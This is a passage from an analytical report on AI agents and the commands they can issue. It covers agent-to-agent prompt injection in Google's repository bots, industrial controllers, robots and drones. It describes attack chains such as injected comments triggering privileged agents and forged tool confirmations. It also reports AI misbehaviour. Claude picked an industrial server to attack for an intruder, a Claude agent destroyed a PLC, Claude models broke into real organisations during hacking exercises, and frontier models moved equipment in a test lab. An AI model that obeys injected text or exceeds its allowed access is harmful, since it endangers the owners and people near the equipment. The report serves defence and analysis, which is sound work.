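The remedy Kaplan describes is to keep security settings outside the shared workspace, where no file inside it can override them. Claude Code and Codex both support this, but at the time neither turned it on by default, and the owner had to configure each agent separately. Willison responded that he should run his agents in a locked-down container, which limits what the programs inside it can reach. That would protect the rest of his computer, but it would not protect two agents sharing the container from each other.

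Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots, had a version of this problem. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that all the agents in a project ran custom code in a shared environment with excessive privileges (SC Media, *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking*, 2026). Someone with only basic permissions could compromise one agent and potentially control every other agent in the project. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026.

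Another case at Google involved a borrowed account. The Agent Development Kit is Google's software for building agents, and its Python version is on GitHub, where outsiders can report faults and propose changes to the code. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) examined the agents that Google used to help manage this repository. A public-facing agent sorted proposals from strangers and could do little more than label them and comment. More powerful agents were reserved for trusted contributors and acted on comments from a trusted contributor's account.

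Google had given the public-facing agent such an account, so an outsider could use prompt injection to make the agent post a comment that set a more powerful agent to work. Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the repository and gained access that let him edit other people's comments and approve changes. That was enough to fake a complete review record for a malicious change. Within days, Google added new agents to the repository with the same weakness and greater powers. One of them could run programs on a machine that held the bot's password and a key to a Google Cloud account. It was restricted to a list of approved programs, but an approved program could start unapproved code.

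The weakness was in the agents that maintained the repository, not in the kit that other developers download. Lisichkin reported it in two parts, on June 2 and June 5, 2026. Google had removed the newer agents' workflows by July 2. It confirmed on July 9 that it had hardened the repository, and on July 21 that it had fixed the second problem. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in its record of AI incidents, also notes the deletion and the patch.

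Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flaw was in a production system, but he demonstrated it in a copy, and there is no report of anyone using it against Google. Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because a human maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change. For the second report, it pointed to an internal review that any code must pass before it enters Google's own codebase. These are good reasons to rate the damage lower, but they also mean that the final check depended on people who would have been looking at a forged record of approval.

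The kit itself had a separate flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities, the kit did not properly check the confirmations that allow an agent to use a tool. An attacker who could insert entries into a session's history could forge a confirmation and run tools without authorization. The record rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. This is the same mistake in shared memory, because the program treated an entry in the history as proof that somebody had approved the action.

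### Refusal rates and access rules

The objection that these studies used old models, and that better-trained ones will refuse, is partly right. Kaplan's agents turned down requests that earlier versions had carried out, and Anthropic's newer models misused access in the weakened sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. Training is worth the effort if only because a model can also respond to circumstances that permissions don't cover. For example, if a message mentions that a worker is clearing a jam, a careful orchestrator may decline to start the belt even though it is authorized to.

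A model can refuse only what it recognizes as wrong. Unlike a request for malware, a request to start a conveyor looks routine. The orchestrator starts the belt dozens of times a day, and a command that came from a parcel label may read exactly like the rest. Kaplan's result shows that agents can also miss a harmful request when each sees only a harmless-looking piece of it. Making the agents more intelligent would not give them the missing information.

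More capable models may also check their partners less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often six models verified a partner's work over a series of games. When the partner was reliable throughout, the four most capable models checked much less often than in games with no history. A Claude Opus model went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, went only from 1.9 to about 1.2, and Gemini Flash hardly changed. An early failure by the partner kept the number of checks higher, though it gradually fell over later games.

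The study did not test harmful requests. It makes sense to stop checking a colleague who is always right, but an agent's record can't show that somebody has just compromised it. An inspection sub-agent that has worked faultlessly for six months still has a perfect record on the day it photographs a hostile label. If the orchestrator has learned to stop checking by then, the attacker benefits from the trust the sub-agent has earned.

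Even a very high refusal rate would not do the job of an access rule, because the two measure different things. Suppose testers draw requests x from a collection D. The refusal rate is

r = Pr(the model refuses x), for x drawn from D

and it predicts the model's behavior only on requests that resemble those in D. An attacker is free to write an x that the testers never thought of, and to keep trying until one works. An access rule can be written as a function

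A(s, a, o) ∈ {allow, deny}

of the sender s, the action a and the object o. The wording of the request is not one of its inputs, so no choice of words changes the result. If the rule denies the inspection sub-agent the command to start the conveyor, it does so on the thousandth attempt as well as the first.

A model that refuses malware in one test may not refuse it in another. In the July version of *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Claude 4 Sonnet was the only one of 17 models that refused to install the malware for any of the three senders. In the later version, which used six forms of each request, it installed the malware for all three. The change of method may not fully explain the different result, but an owner who relied on the first version's finding would have been misled.

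The same study includes a small test of limiting the tool itself. The researchers gave sub-agents running on GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for a simple network check, and none of them carried out the peer's harmful request. The same three models all carried it out when the tool was built around a more versatile program. The narrow tool passed on its input without checking it, and harmful requests from a user or a document still got through. Limits have to cover a tool's input as well as which tools an agent may use.

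The Google case shows that an access rule can fail even when it is enforced correctly. The repository allowed only trusted contributors to call the powerful agents, and the comment did come from a trusted account. The mistake was to let an agent that reads strangers' text use that account. In the notation above, A worked as designed, but s stood for two very different senders. Lisichkin recommends that each agent have its own identity with narrow permissions, and that no agent be able to trigger a more privileged one without a control that a prompt injection can't forge.

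Saboo and Dong (2026) give a related reason for checks inside the system in Google's guidance, *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. A model chooses its own path through a task in unstructured language, which security at the outer boundary cannot monitor. Promptfoo recommends treating a request from a peer agent with the same suspicion as one from an outside user, and having a component with fixed rules check each tool call before it runs.

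An owner can set such rules for every agent in a single warehouse, but Reid and colleagues point out that no single owner can do so when agents from several organizations work together. If a delivery company's agent sends the warehouse's orchestrator a request to move a parcel, the warehouse's owner can't retrain that agent, inspect its instructions or narrow its permissions. The owner can still decide which requests the warehouse's machines will accept.

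## Industrial controllers and the commands they accept

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run water pumps, production lines and power equipment. Many older PLCs carry out any correctly formed command, whichever computer on the network sent it, so an AI agent with a connection can command one without stealing a password or persuading another agent. Engineers call these controllers and the computers that supervise them operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in an office.

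### How people command a PLC

A PLC repeats a short cycle, typically many times a second. It reads its sensors, runs its program and sets the signals that drive the equipment. Write x for the sensor readings, m for the values in the controller's memory, f for the program and y for the output signals. Each cycle computes

(y, m′) = f(x, m)

where m′ is the memory that the next cycle starts from. For the warehouse conveyor, x might include a switch on the safety guard, m a start request and a speed setting, and y the signal to the motor.

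An operator usually commands the PLC from a screen that shows the readings and has buttons for common actions. Pressing "start" changes a value in m, and the program responds in its next cycle. If f contains a rule that the motor stays off while the guard is open, pressing the button doesn't override that rule. Larger plants use supervisory software, known as SCADA, to monitor and command many controllers from one control room.

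An engineering workstation gives its user more power, because engineers use it to write f and load it into the PLC. Anyone who controls the workstation can delete the rule about the guard. In the warehouse, only the maintenance engineer is authorized to change f. The orchestrator is allowed only to start and stop the belt, by changing one value in m. But an older PLC may not enforce these limits, and the connection that accepts a start request may also accept a new speed or a new program.

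The operator's screen also depends on the network. It displays whatever values it receives, so an intruder who alters them can make a stopped belt appear to be running normally.

### Why older controllers don't check the sender

Modbus is a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages between machines. The controller maker Modicon published it in 1979, and it is still widely used. A basic Modbus message contains the address of the receiving device, a number identifying the requested function, the data and a checksum that detects transmission errors but not forgery. It has no field for a credential, so the controller cannot use the message to verify who sent it.

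This was a reasonable design at the time, because the cable connected a few devices in one building, and a stranger who could reach it could usually reach the machine's own switches too. Companies later linked their plants to office networks to collect production figures, and to the internet so that contractors could do maintenance remotely. The plants kept the old protocols, and a stranger could now reach the devices without entering the building. Capra, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*, argue that defenders now have to defeat threats "already lurking within OT systems".

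Newer versions of several protocols authenticate the sender, but plants are slow to adopt them. A controller may run for twenty years, replacing it can mean stopping production, and the new one has to work with equipment from other makers. Engineers also worry that a password could lock out an operator during an emergency. That worry justifies letting anyone in the building stop a conveyor, but not letting anyone on the network start it or replace its program. For some equipment, even accepting a stop command without a password is dangerous. Stopping a cooling pump, for example, can do more harm than leaving it on.

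Other controllers have checks that their owners haven't turned on. The joint US advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) recommends that owners enable the passwords and write protection on their Siemens controllers. Owners can fix this by changing a setting, but a controller that supports only basic Modbus needs a separate device in front of it to do the checking.

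### Advice and direct control

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate expect AI to help plants mainly by raising efficiency, improving decisions and cutting costs. They also warn that a model of an industrial process can drift from the real process over time, and that AI can lead people or systems to bypass safety procedures.

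AI can do much of this work without sending commands to equipment. It can search manuals, predict that a bearing will fail or draft a controller program for an engineer to review. Some AI systems have also controlled equipment directly. In 2016 Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and operators applied them. In 2018 Google let a new version apply the settings itself, while a local control system verified each instruction and operators could switch the AI off. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa let an AI system control part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. These systems were built for one purpose and adjusted a fixed set of values, whereas an AI agent built on a language model may choose among many tools and use them in ways its owner did not foresee.

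It is harder to tell how far plants have handed control to that newer kind of agent. SANS (2026), a security training organization, announced a survey of industrial companies that covers "AI systems now connected to the control systems themselves". Some plants have evidently connected such systems, but the phrase could describe agents that only read temperatures as well as agents that open valves, and it is unclear how many do each.

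The distinction can also disappear in practice. The warehouse's owner would probably describe the inspection sub-agent's role with the conveyor as passive, even though its status connection may also let it start the belt. Human review does not always preserve the distinction either, because an engineer who loads an AI-written program without reading it has let the AI control the machine.

### Attacks by people using AI

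In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves metropolitan Monterrey, Mexico. The intruder also compromised several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to help with the utility breach. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered files, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

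The intruder used Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and refine the tools, including one program of 17,000 lines, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The intruder asked Claude to gather information about the utility's office network. Claude found a server that carried data between the industrial equipment and the office, identified it as a possible route to the control systems and rated it a valuable target. Nobody had given Claude any industrial background, and the intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment.

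A single password protected the server's login page. Claude tried a large number of likely passwords and none worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had breached the control side. The evidence consists of recovered files, so it can't rule out an attempt that left no trace in them, but it gives no reason to think anyone sent a command to a pump.

A person chose the victims and directed the work, but Claude chose the industrial target. Not knowing industrial systems used to be an obstacle for ordinary intruders, and here Claude supplied the knowledge within hours of gaining access to the network.

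In the attacks on Siemens controllers, people used AI at an earlier stage, to write scripts that they then used to reach PLCs that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from it. The agencies' advisory, AA26-231A, came out on August 19, according to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The advisory covers five series of S7 controllers, including models that run safety functions, in sectors such as energy, water, chemicals and food.

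Many of the targets had default or minimal authentication. The scripts imitated legitimate monitoring software and let the attackers read and change the controllers' memory, settings and programs. In the notation above, the attackers could change both m and f. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA nevertheless judge that the attackers were probably still preparing to cause disruption later, by testing their methods on particular controller models and learning how each site worked. The agencies describe accidents and damaged equipment as risks, but do not report that this campaign had caused any.

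Siemens stressed in an email that the advisory "does not describe new vulnerabilities", according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. The company attributed the problem to new techniques against possible misconfigurations and insecure operation. Siemens has an interest in pointing to its customers' settings, but the advisory largely supports it on the weak authentication. The advisory doesn't support blaming settings alone, because the agencies also warn of known flaws in outdated controller software and urge owners to install the patches.

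In the agencies' view, AI sped up the work and reduced the expertise it required. A working script can run without an AI model, so a safeguard inside the model might prevent the script from being written but has no effect on a finished copy. A password on the controller works against commands from either the model or the script.

Exposed controllers are dangerous even without AI. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that, over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The attacks on the utilities caused flooding and loss of pressure.

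### Tests on real equipment

A sender that can't get in through an open interface may still get in by exploiting a software flaw. In September 2026 the security company Forescout published a test of how well AI could exploit such a flaw in a PLC made by WAGO. A file-transfer service on the PLC failed to check the length of its input, which let an outsider run code on the controller without logging in. Forescout already had a working attack on one WAGO controller and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar one. Claude had the earlier attack, a copy of the second controller's software and the physical device to test on, but no source code.

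The first attempts failed. Claude followed false leads and analysed irrelevant code, and a researcher repeatedly had to redirect it. The team replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the stronger Opus 4.6 and told it to ask for help when it was unsure. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees. By the end, the controller was running the researchers' code and sending messages to their computer, but neither of the two working versions operated any equipment.

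The researchers then asked Claude to turn this into a lasting means of remote control. One of its experiments overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could arguably have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the controller.

The test is weak evidence of what current models can do, because stronger ones were already available by the time Forescout published it. It remains useful as an example of accidental damage, since Claude was doing what the researchers had asked, on a device they owned, and still broke it beyond repair. Forescout considers this kind of mistake by an authorized agent a more immediate risk than an agent that decides on its own to attack a controller. Restoring a backup can often undo a bad change made by an office program, but a PLC with damaged memory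 may need replacing, and the process it ran may have to stop in the meantime.

In October, the consulting firm Booz Allen published much stronger results. Its engineers built an isolated mock manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, supervisory software, a motor drive and a robotic arm. They gave frontier models the boundaries of the network sections but no code, engineering documents or industrial guidance. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios and in one case went from the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

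In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it. In another, a model replaced the displays in the control room. Pogorelec describes a third test, in which a model worked out how to impersonate a device that a protective relay was configured to communicate with. The relay cuts off power when it detects an electrical fault, and the model identified the relay as important for safety. Impersonating the device could have let the model listen in and, in the right conditions, take control.

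The models planned and carried out the intrusions largely by themselves, but people set their objectives, and the test's rules required a person to approve every action with a physical effect. "Eight out of eight" counts objectives, not attempts, so it is not a success rate. The 16-minute figure comes from a single run and measures the time needed to reach the control network and act there, not to disrupt a plant.

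The laboratory also had weaknesses that helped the models. Its engineers had segmented the network into zones, but one gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices in both of the plant's production areas, including every PLC the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore send commands from one area to the other. The models also relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' ordinary protocols. A plant with better passwords and fewer standing connections would be a harder target, but the results don't show how much harder. The Siemens advisory does show that default passwords are common enough in real plants for attackers to look for them.

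### Is this a new industrial capability?

| Case | What people did | What the models did | Outcome on the control side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Chose the victims and directed the intrusion | Wrote the tools; singled out the industrial server | Login attempts failed |
| Siemens controllers | Found the targets and deployed the scripts | Wrote the scripts | Attackers gained access to exposed PLCs; the agencies report preparation, not disruption |
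| Forescout's WAGO test | Supplied an earlier attack and guided the work | Adapted the attack and tested it | Code ran on the PLC; a later experiment destroyed it |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | Set the objectives and approved physical actions | Planned and carried out the intrusions | All eight objectives met; a robotic arm moved |

After studying the Monterrey files, Dragos concluded that current models "do not provide novel ICS [industrial control systems] or OT-specific capabilities". It added that nobody had observed attackers using autonomous AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and that people had sometimes exaggerated the danger in public discussion. Five months after the date Pogorelec gives for that analysis, models in the Booz Allen laboratory moved a robotic arm.

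The two findings are compatible if "capability" means a technique. In both cases the models mostly used methods a skilled engineer would already know, and Pogorelec reads the two reports as agreeing on this. The models reduced the time and the number of specialists required. A single run in the laboratory combined work that had previously taken several experts days.

But a capability can also mean the ability to complete the whole job, and in that sense the October results go well beyond Monterrey, where the model identified a promising server and then failed at its login page. The laboratory models started with very little information, but they got past obstacles, reached controllers and commanded equipment. The difference is probably due partly to better models and partly to weaker defences in the laboratory. Separating the two would require running the same models against both networks.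 Dragos's conclusion is good evidence of what one intruder achieved in early 2026, but it doesn't establish a limit on what models could do by the end of the year.

All three companies behind these findings sell security. Dragos' *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity* advertises visibility and threat detection for industrial networks, both of which Dragos also recommends in its Monterrey analysis. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* offers industrial assessments and testing. Booz Allen has also introduced a product meant to disrupt autonomous AI attackers, so it has a commercial interest in the result that AI outpaces human defenders. Forescout ends its report with an invitation to subscribe to its threat updates.

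These interests give more reason to be careful with broad claims, such as that prevention is no longer enough, than to doubt the specific events. Dragos reported a failed attack and criticized the hype around autonomous AI, and Forescout reported that its own experiment was expensive and destroyed the equipment. The Booz Allen results most need to be repeated by somebody with nothing to sell, preferably with a count of failed runs and a second network without default passwords.

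No agent in the four cases set out to command industrial equipment unprompted. Monterrey comes closest, because Claude itself picked the industrial server, but it was working for an intruder. Agents have exceeded their assignments elsewhere, as when Claude models broke into real organizations during hacking exercises. Those agents attacked ordinary computer systems, while the Booz Allen models attacked industrial ones with permission. An agent as reckless as the first group and as skilled as the second could take over a PLC it happened to reach. This is an inference from separate tests, and it doesn't show how likely such an event is.

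### Which checks held

At Monterrey, a password that Claude couldn't guess kept it out. The login page had no other barrier, so a default password would probably have let the model in. In the Booz Allen tests, firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found a way around them. A controller at first rejected a command to stop. In one run, a local setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

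The local setting made the motor unavailable for a remote start, whoever sent the command, so it did not depend on identifying the sender. Safety interlocks similarly block a dangerous action regardless of who requests it. One blocked run can't show that such a setting would always work, especially against a sender that can change the controller's program.

A password on each PLC is not sufficient, as the gateway with 14 open connections shows. The gateway had already logged in, so a command that an intruder sent through it would come from a legitimate sender. Because of this ambient authority, a model that gained control of the gateway would not need the controllers' passwords. To limit the damage, an owner would have to restrict the gateway itself, for example by letting it read from most controllers but write to only a few.

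NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend that owners start by listing their controllers and checking which ones are reachable from the internet. An owner may not realize that remote access set up by a contractor exposes the PLC. The agencies then advise owners to remove that exposure, separate the industrial network from the office network, and accept programming connections only from approved engineering workstations.

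A list of approved workstations is useful, but it identifies only the computer, not the person or program using it. If the maintenance engineer installs a coding agent on an approved workstation, the PLC will accept a new program from the agent just as it would from the engineer. The agencies also recommend approving in advance which software may run on these computers. This helps block unknown programs but doesn't stop an approved agent from making a bad change.

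Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. The agencies suggest looking for changes outside maintenance hours, changes with no matching work order, and differences between the program on the controller and the engineer's stored copy. These are good signs of an intrusion, but a weekly comparison won't stop an attacker who needs 16 minutes. Faster detection helps only if something can act on it. Forescout points out that defenders who need a person to approve every response may struggle to keep up, and recommends deciding in advance which responses to automate and how to reverse them. In a plant, however, an automated response to a false alarm can cut off a controller and stop a process that people depend on.

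In the warehouse, the owner could start by sending the belt's status to the inspection sub-agent through a one-way link, so that the sub-agent cannot send commands to the PLC. The PLC, or a device in front of it, could then accept start and stop requests only from the orchestrator and the operator's screen, and new programs only from the engineer's workstation. The sub-agent could no longer start the belt directly, even if it misread its task or followed an instruction on a parcel label, but it could still ask the orchestrator to start it.

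## Drones and robots and the commands they accept

Many drones and robots accept commands in more than one way. An owner may steer the machine with a handset, use a phone app that goes through the maker's cloud service, or give it instructions in ordinary language. Each path has different checks, and an AI agent can take control of the machine by getting past the checks on just one path.

### Three command paths

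A local radio link connects the machine to a nearby handset, phone or ground station by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a dedicated radio. The machine typically checks that the sender has paired with it or knows the Wi-Fi password. Unless the owner has set it up to require signed commands, it may not check the sender again with each command, so another program on the same network can impersonate the operator. The sender normally has to be within radio range, which gives some protection.

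A cloud service removes that protection. The robot stays connected to its maker's servers, and the owner's app logs in to the same servers to send commands. The servers should check who is logged in and whether that account owns the robot. The robot usually accepts any command from these servers, including one they should have blocked.

Some robots also have an AI model that turns spoken words or camera images into movement. The model may refuse a request that looks dangerous, but it usually has no reliable way to tell who is speaking. The movement it chooses then reaches the motors as a legitimate command from the robot's own software.

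A fault in the cloud service can expose a whole fleet because one set of servers decides who may command every robot. Take the access rule A(s, a, o), where s is the sender, a the action and o the object, and write R(s) for the machines that a sender can command:

R(s) = {o : A(s, a, o) = allow for at least one action a}

For the owner of one vacuum cleaner, R(s) should contain only that machine. If the servers check only that the sender has a valid login, the answer no longer depends on o, so R(s) contains every machine they handle. A flaw in the radio link may also affect every robot of the same model, but an intruder generally has to get close to each one or find a way to spread from robot to robot.

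### The DJI Romo case

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and built an app that used its token. The servers accepted the token and also gave the app access to thousands of vacuums belonging to other people.

The story comes from The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, published on February 14. Much of the later coverage repeats it secondhand or thirdhand. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, relied on Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, which reports that Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge.

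The published counts range from 6,700 to more than 10,000, but they don't conflict. During a live demonstration on February 10, Azdoufal's laptop catalogued 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries within nine minutes. "Roughly 7,000" is that number rounded. TechSpot explains that the larger figure includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. All of these figures are for devices that reported to the app, not vacuums that anyone drove.

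The Verge saw some of this access directly. When its reporter supplied the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home in another country. He also opened the camera feed of his own vacuum without entering its PIN. DJI had by then blocked him from steering other people's vacuums or watching through their cameras, so the evidence for those abilities is mainly his account of an earlier test with a friend. However, DJI admitted that the fault could in theory have exposed live video.

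About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem the previous week. It later said that a first patch, on February 8, had not reached all its servers and that a second, on February 10, completed the fix. By the next morning the app could not reach any vacuums, even Azdoufal's own. Owners did not have to install anything, because the fault was on DJI's side.

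According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company itself found the fault in late January, two outside researchers then reported it, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. After the repair, he said other flaws remained, including the one that let him skip the PIN. DJI eventually paid him a reward of $30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

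DJI stressed that the vacuums had always encrypted their traffic. Encryption is a good defence against interception, but Azdoufal's app had used a genuine token to log in to the servers, which sent it other people's data in readable form. DJI had authenticated the app correctly but had failed to check whether it was authorized to command or watch each vacuum.

Claude Code helped Azdoufal build the controller he had asked for. The AI did not seek control of anything, and neither of them was looking for other people's vacuums. Claude Code probably made the discovery easier, since Azdoufal isn't a security professional and was doing this for fun.

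An agent could gain the same kind of access by accident, with no person watching. Suppose the maker of the warehouse's drones had made DJI's mistake. The inspection sub-agent's token for drone 2 would then also work on drones in other companies' buildings, and if the sub-agent requested a list of available drones, the list might include all of them. The sub-agent could then take control of another company's drone just by choosing the one with the fullest battery.

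### The same mistake at Shark

In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 disclosed a similar fault in Shark robot vacuums. Each vacuum had a digital certificate that identified it to a cloud service hosted by Amazon, but nothing restricted the certificate to that vacuum. Someone who extracted it could run commands with full privileges on other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region, a geographical group of data centres. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a security tester who calls the fault "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

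Tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816 (44%) responded to a probe. As with the Romo, these figures measure how many machines were within reach. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself.

The maker, SharkNinja, could fix the fault by narrowing the certificates' permissions in its own Amazon account, without changing any software on the vacuums. The fix still took until July 20, though tokay0 says he reported the problem on March 1. A company can fix a fault in its cloud service for every customer at once, but until it does, an owner can do little except disconnect the vacuum.

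### Flaws in walking robots and drones

Walking robots can do more physical damage than vacuums, and several commercial models have had serious faults in their local links. The table lists the missing check, the possible outcome and the remedy for each fault.

| Robot and date of disclosure | Missing or faulty check | What an intruder could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1, September 2025 | Bluetooth set-up accepted hostile input | Take full control and spread to robots nearby | Check the input and the sender |
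| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, October 2025 | The command link had no authentication or encryption | Impersonate the operator's tablet | Authenticate and encrypt commands; the advisory reported no fix |
| Unitree Go2, February 2026 | The robot accepted programs from its local network without checking the sender | Run code on the robot | Authenticate the sender |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, July 2026 | The control interface had no login | Steer the robot, watch its cameras and use its emergency stop | Require a login; the advisory reported no fix |
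| Unitree G1 EDU, August 2026 | The cloud service did not check who owned a robot, and the robot's software had flaws | Take full control from Bluetooth range | Ownership check added in July; new firmware in September |

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a radio protocol that, like the old industrial ones, accepted any valid command, whoever sent it. The robot could also connect over the mobile phone network, so an intruder might not have to be nearby. A later INCIBE advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), covers newer software and includes a flaw that let an intruder disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. This is especially serious in a robot because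 many safety plans assume that a person can step in.

Unitree, a Chinese company, makes relatively cheap four-legged and humanoid robots. Its 2025 flaw affected four models because they shared software (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, 2025). The researchers who found it warned that an infected robot could scan for others within Bluetooth range and compromise them automatically (IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*). If it spread this way, a local flaw would have some of the reach of a cloud fault.

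Unitree's cloud service would give any customer the secret key to somebody else's robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Security researcher Olivier Laflamme used one of these keys to pass the robot's Bluetooth login, then exploited a software flaw to take it over. He tested whether the attack could spread, but only between two robots in one room. Adding an ownership check to the cloud service was enough to stop his demonstrated attack, even before Unitree fixed the robot itself. Unitree's September firmware reportedly blocks the attack too, though Laflamme has not verified this.

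New flaws keep appearing in Unitree's robots. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical one in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 and published on October 24, with no known attacks at the time. A long list of disclosures doesn't show that Unitree's robots are the least secure, since they may also be easier to study. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) studied the Go2 because it is common, affordable and easy to take apart, and other researchers have the same reasons. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, but they also found that the robot sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds large differences between makers and reports that specialists often treat Boston Dynamics'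 Spot as the benchmark.

On December 2, 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that of 255 flaws specific to robots, an intruder could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software, though some of the other robot flaws may have been fixed without public notice. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

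The evidence on flying drones is more reassuring. The security firm OnDefend tested two DJI models between October 2025 and March 2026, including attempts to jam their radio links, replay old commands and inject new ones. According to DJI (2026), the firm reported "no viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization" and no flaw above low risk. DJI authorized the assessment and is using it to contest US restrictions on its products, but OnDefend bought the consumer drones in shops without telling DJI.

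In August, INCIBE published a critical flaw in 16 DJI models, including one of the two that OnDefend had tested. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026) says that the drones shared built-in login details, which an intruder on the drone's internal network could use to fill its storage. This could stop the drone from recording flights and perhaps from receiving updates. It would not let the intruder fly the drone, so OnDefend's finding about hijacking still stands. However, its finding of no serious flaws looks less complete than it did in May.

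### Robots that follow words and pictures

In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania showed that carefully worded requests could lead robots controlled by language models, including a Unitree Go2, to perform harmful actions that the models refused when asked directly. Developers have since replaced those models, so the success rates are out of date, but newer demonstrations have shown the same weakness.

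At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, researchers from VicOne, a vehicle and robot security company, showed a robot dog that ran on a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces movements. They had trained it to take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and make a heart gesture when it saw a smiling woman. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes how the dog switched to punching after a researcher placed a printed flyer with words about combat in front of the woman's picture.

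This is prompt injection with a physical result, and it required no access to the dog's network. It shows that text in view of a camera can change what a robot does. However, the conditions strongly favoured the company's demonstration, because the company had trained the dog to fight and gave it only two reactions to choose between. A robot with a wider range of behaviour and some training in refusal might be harder to misdirect.

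*Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) reports that presenters at the Black Hat conference in the United States in August talked to a Go2 and got it to attack a person. Like the flyer, this was a staged demonstration, so it can't show how often such an attack would work on robots in ordinary use.

A better-trained model would help with both demonstrations but not with most of the flaws in the table, since an intruder who controls the robot's computer doesn't need to mislead its model. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* criticizes security research for treating robots mainly as bodies attached to a language model, and argues that the weaknesses are found throughout the system. Protecting against a misled model also depends partly on safeguards outside it, such as a separate component that limits how fast the robot can move near people.

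### RAND's argument about hijacked robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if an adversary could hijack very large numbers of robots. Millions of vehicles, drones and household robots are already in use, and the researchers expect many more, including humanoids that can do a wide range of tasks. They also consider the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. A hostile state, or an AGI acting against human interests, might find a flaw common to many robots and use it to control them all at once. In their worst case, the hijacked robots carry out a coordinated attack on a country's infrastructure.

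They do not present this as the likely outcome. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could control much of the danger if companies applied them properly. Some steps of the argument have much more evidence than others.

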